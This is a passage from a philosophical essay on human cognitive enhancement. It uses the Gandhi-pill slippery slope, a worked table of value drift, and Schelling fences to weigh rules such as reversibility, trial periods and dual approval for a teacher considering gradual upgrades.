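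Gandhi then gets the same offer again. After careful thought, he might decide to take five pills for five million dollars, going down to 95 per cent but no further. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about non-violence than the original did, and 90 per cent seems quite safe to him. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five points more violent, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

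If value rises and then falls, as Agar suggests, the same thing could happen to the teacher. Suppose that going up by *d* levels is worth *d* − *d*²/10 to her, whatever level she starts from. The first term is her gain in ability, and the second is her loss from moving away from what she now cares about, which grows faster. The table shows how she would rate each level from each starting point.

| Where she is when she judges | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 15 | Level 20 | Level 25 |
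|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −20 | −37.5 |
| Level 5 | −7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −20 |
| Level 10 | −20 | −7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Level 15 | −37.5 | −20 | −7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

In every row the ratings rise and then fall, as Agar predicts, but the best level is always five above the woman's own level when she judges. The teacher, at level 0, would choose level 5 and thinks level 20 would be a disaster. Yet if she moves each time to the level she then likes best, she reaches level 20 after four sensible decisions.

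Whether she ever stops depends on how far her values move with her abilities. In the table they move all the way, so she never stops. If her outlook moved only half as far as her abilities, she would go up 5 levels, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and would never pass level 10. In general, if a share *k* of each rise carries over into her outlook, her level approaches 5/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is a half and 50 when it is nine-tenths. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a gradual path is much safer for a person with some fixed values than for one whose values all drift. This calculation concerns whether she would ever want to stop, whereas the earlier one, in which each upgrade kept 95 per cent of her psychological links, concerned how much of her would remain.

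Alexander doesn't think Gandhi should refuse the first pill, since he could do a lot of good with a million dollars and would hardly change. He suggests a fence, meaning a limit set in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who need to coordinate often settle on a point that stands out, even if nothing else recommends it. Two strangers who had to meet in New York without arranging a time or place might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Gandhi could pick such a point, say five pills, and swear never to go beyond it. If he doubted his willpower, he could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

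Alexander uses the same method on himself. If he plays the computer game *Civilization* late at night and allows himself ten more minutes, he will want another ten when they run out, and may still be playing at sunrise. So he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight. Beeminder, a company whose customers agree to pay it money if they break their resolutions, also published the essay on its blog, as *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*.

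These methods assume that the person can't get round the fence. Danaher, writing for IEET, similarly treats enhancement as a game that someone plays against her future self, like a person deciding whether to start smoking. The future smoker will want cigarettes, so the present non-smoker has to limit his future options, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The rope held Ulysses because hearing the Sirens didn't make him better at escaping, whereas each upgrade would make the teacher better at persuading the friend who holds her possessions. She would need to set up her fence early and make the next upgrade physically hard to get, instead of relying on a promise.

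A fence also protects whatever values a person has when she builds it, good or bad. Fences look wise in Gandhi's story because he starts as a good man and the pills make him worse. If a violent man took pills that made him 1 per cent gentler each time, we would be sorry if he had sworn to stop at five. The teacher is probably wrong about some things too, and a strict limit would stop her from finding out which.

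Agar's line between moderate and radical enhancement might work better as a practical limit than as a claim about where value begins to fall. It is easy to recognise because people already know roughly what the best human memory or mathematical ability is like. Below it, the teacher can ask people with those abilities how they live, and her husband has some hope of noticing if she is going wrong. Beyond it, nobody can tell her what to expect. The line blurs when she combines many abilities, so she would have to decide in advance whether to apply it to each ability separately or to all of them together. The limit needn't be absolute, and Agar himself says that people should go ahead with having posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse.

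### Rules for slowing down or stopping

The teacher could adopt other rules, with or without a fence. One is to accept only changes that doctors can reverse. This protects her well against accidents. If an implant gave her headaches or made her cold towards her sister, a surgeon could turn it off, as doctors can with deep brain stimulation. The rule protects her much less against a change of values, because she would have to want to go back. One section of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* is titled "The Rational Irreversibility of Some Transformative Changes". In the table above, for example, she rates a return to level 0 at −37.5 when she is at level 15, so an off switch that only she can use won't bring her back. A return could also be cruel if she could no longer understand the friends she had made and the work she had begun.

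In a trial period, the implant could switch itself off after six months and stay off unless the teacher, back at her old level, asked to have it on again. She would then decide with her old values and some experience of both lives, which is close to what Mill wanted from a judge. This could work very well if the implant improved her memory. At the far level it might work badly, because a brain that can't form the new concepts probably can't remember them properly either. She might recall only that everything had seemed wonderfully clear, as people sometimes do after a dream or a drug. Six months is also too short to show how the implant would affect a marriage over twenty years.

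She could instead require two approvals for every step, one from herself just before it and one from the teacher who started. The starting teacher can't be there to vote, but she can write down what she would accept and ask someone she trusts to apply it. In the table, this rule stops her at level 10, where the first teacher would be no better or worse off than if she had stayed as she was. It would have stopped Gandhi too. Approval after each step is also useful, because a later self may discover pain or loneliness that nobody foresaw, but it is too easy to obtain to be enough by itself. In Brennan's repeated votes, the first generation is never consulted again, so they lack the part of this rule that prevents drift. The drawback is that the first teacher knows least and may forbid something she would have been right to want.

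Augmenting a family together keeps the teacher, her husband and her sister able to relate to one another, even if their individual values change. But it puts pressure on anyone who would rather not take part, and a sister who agrees only because she is afraid of losing the teacher hasn't chosen freely. It also leaves the family without the people best placed to notice a change, because if their values all drift in the same direction at the same speed, none of them will notice much. A family that did this might be wise to augment its members in turn, so that at each stage somebody who hasn't yet changed can say how the others seem.

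Brennan thinks people should practise using such witnesses. He draws on work about patients with brain implants that recommends watching one's own reactions, trying out new situations, and asking friends, relatives and experts what they have noticed. He also argues that people who seek enhancement will cope with changes in themselves more easily than patients do, because they wanted to change. That may well be true, but wanting to change also makes them worse at noticing a change they should have refused. A Parkinson's patient who suddenly feels like a stranger to himself will probably complain to his doctor, while an enthusiast with the same feeling might think the implant was working.

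The last rule is to leave certain traits untouched. The teacher could have her memory and reasoning improved but refuse any treatment aimed at her affections, her humour or her conscience. This addresses the cause of the drift, because in the calculation above, fixed values bring the steps to an end. Surgeons may not be able to leave those traits untouched, since the parts of a brain affect one another and her patience depends partly on what she finds difficult. She has more control over what she does. She could keep ringing her sister on Sundays and going to the Thursday card games with her extra abilities switched off, so that she sometimes loses.
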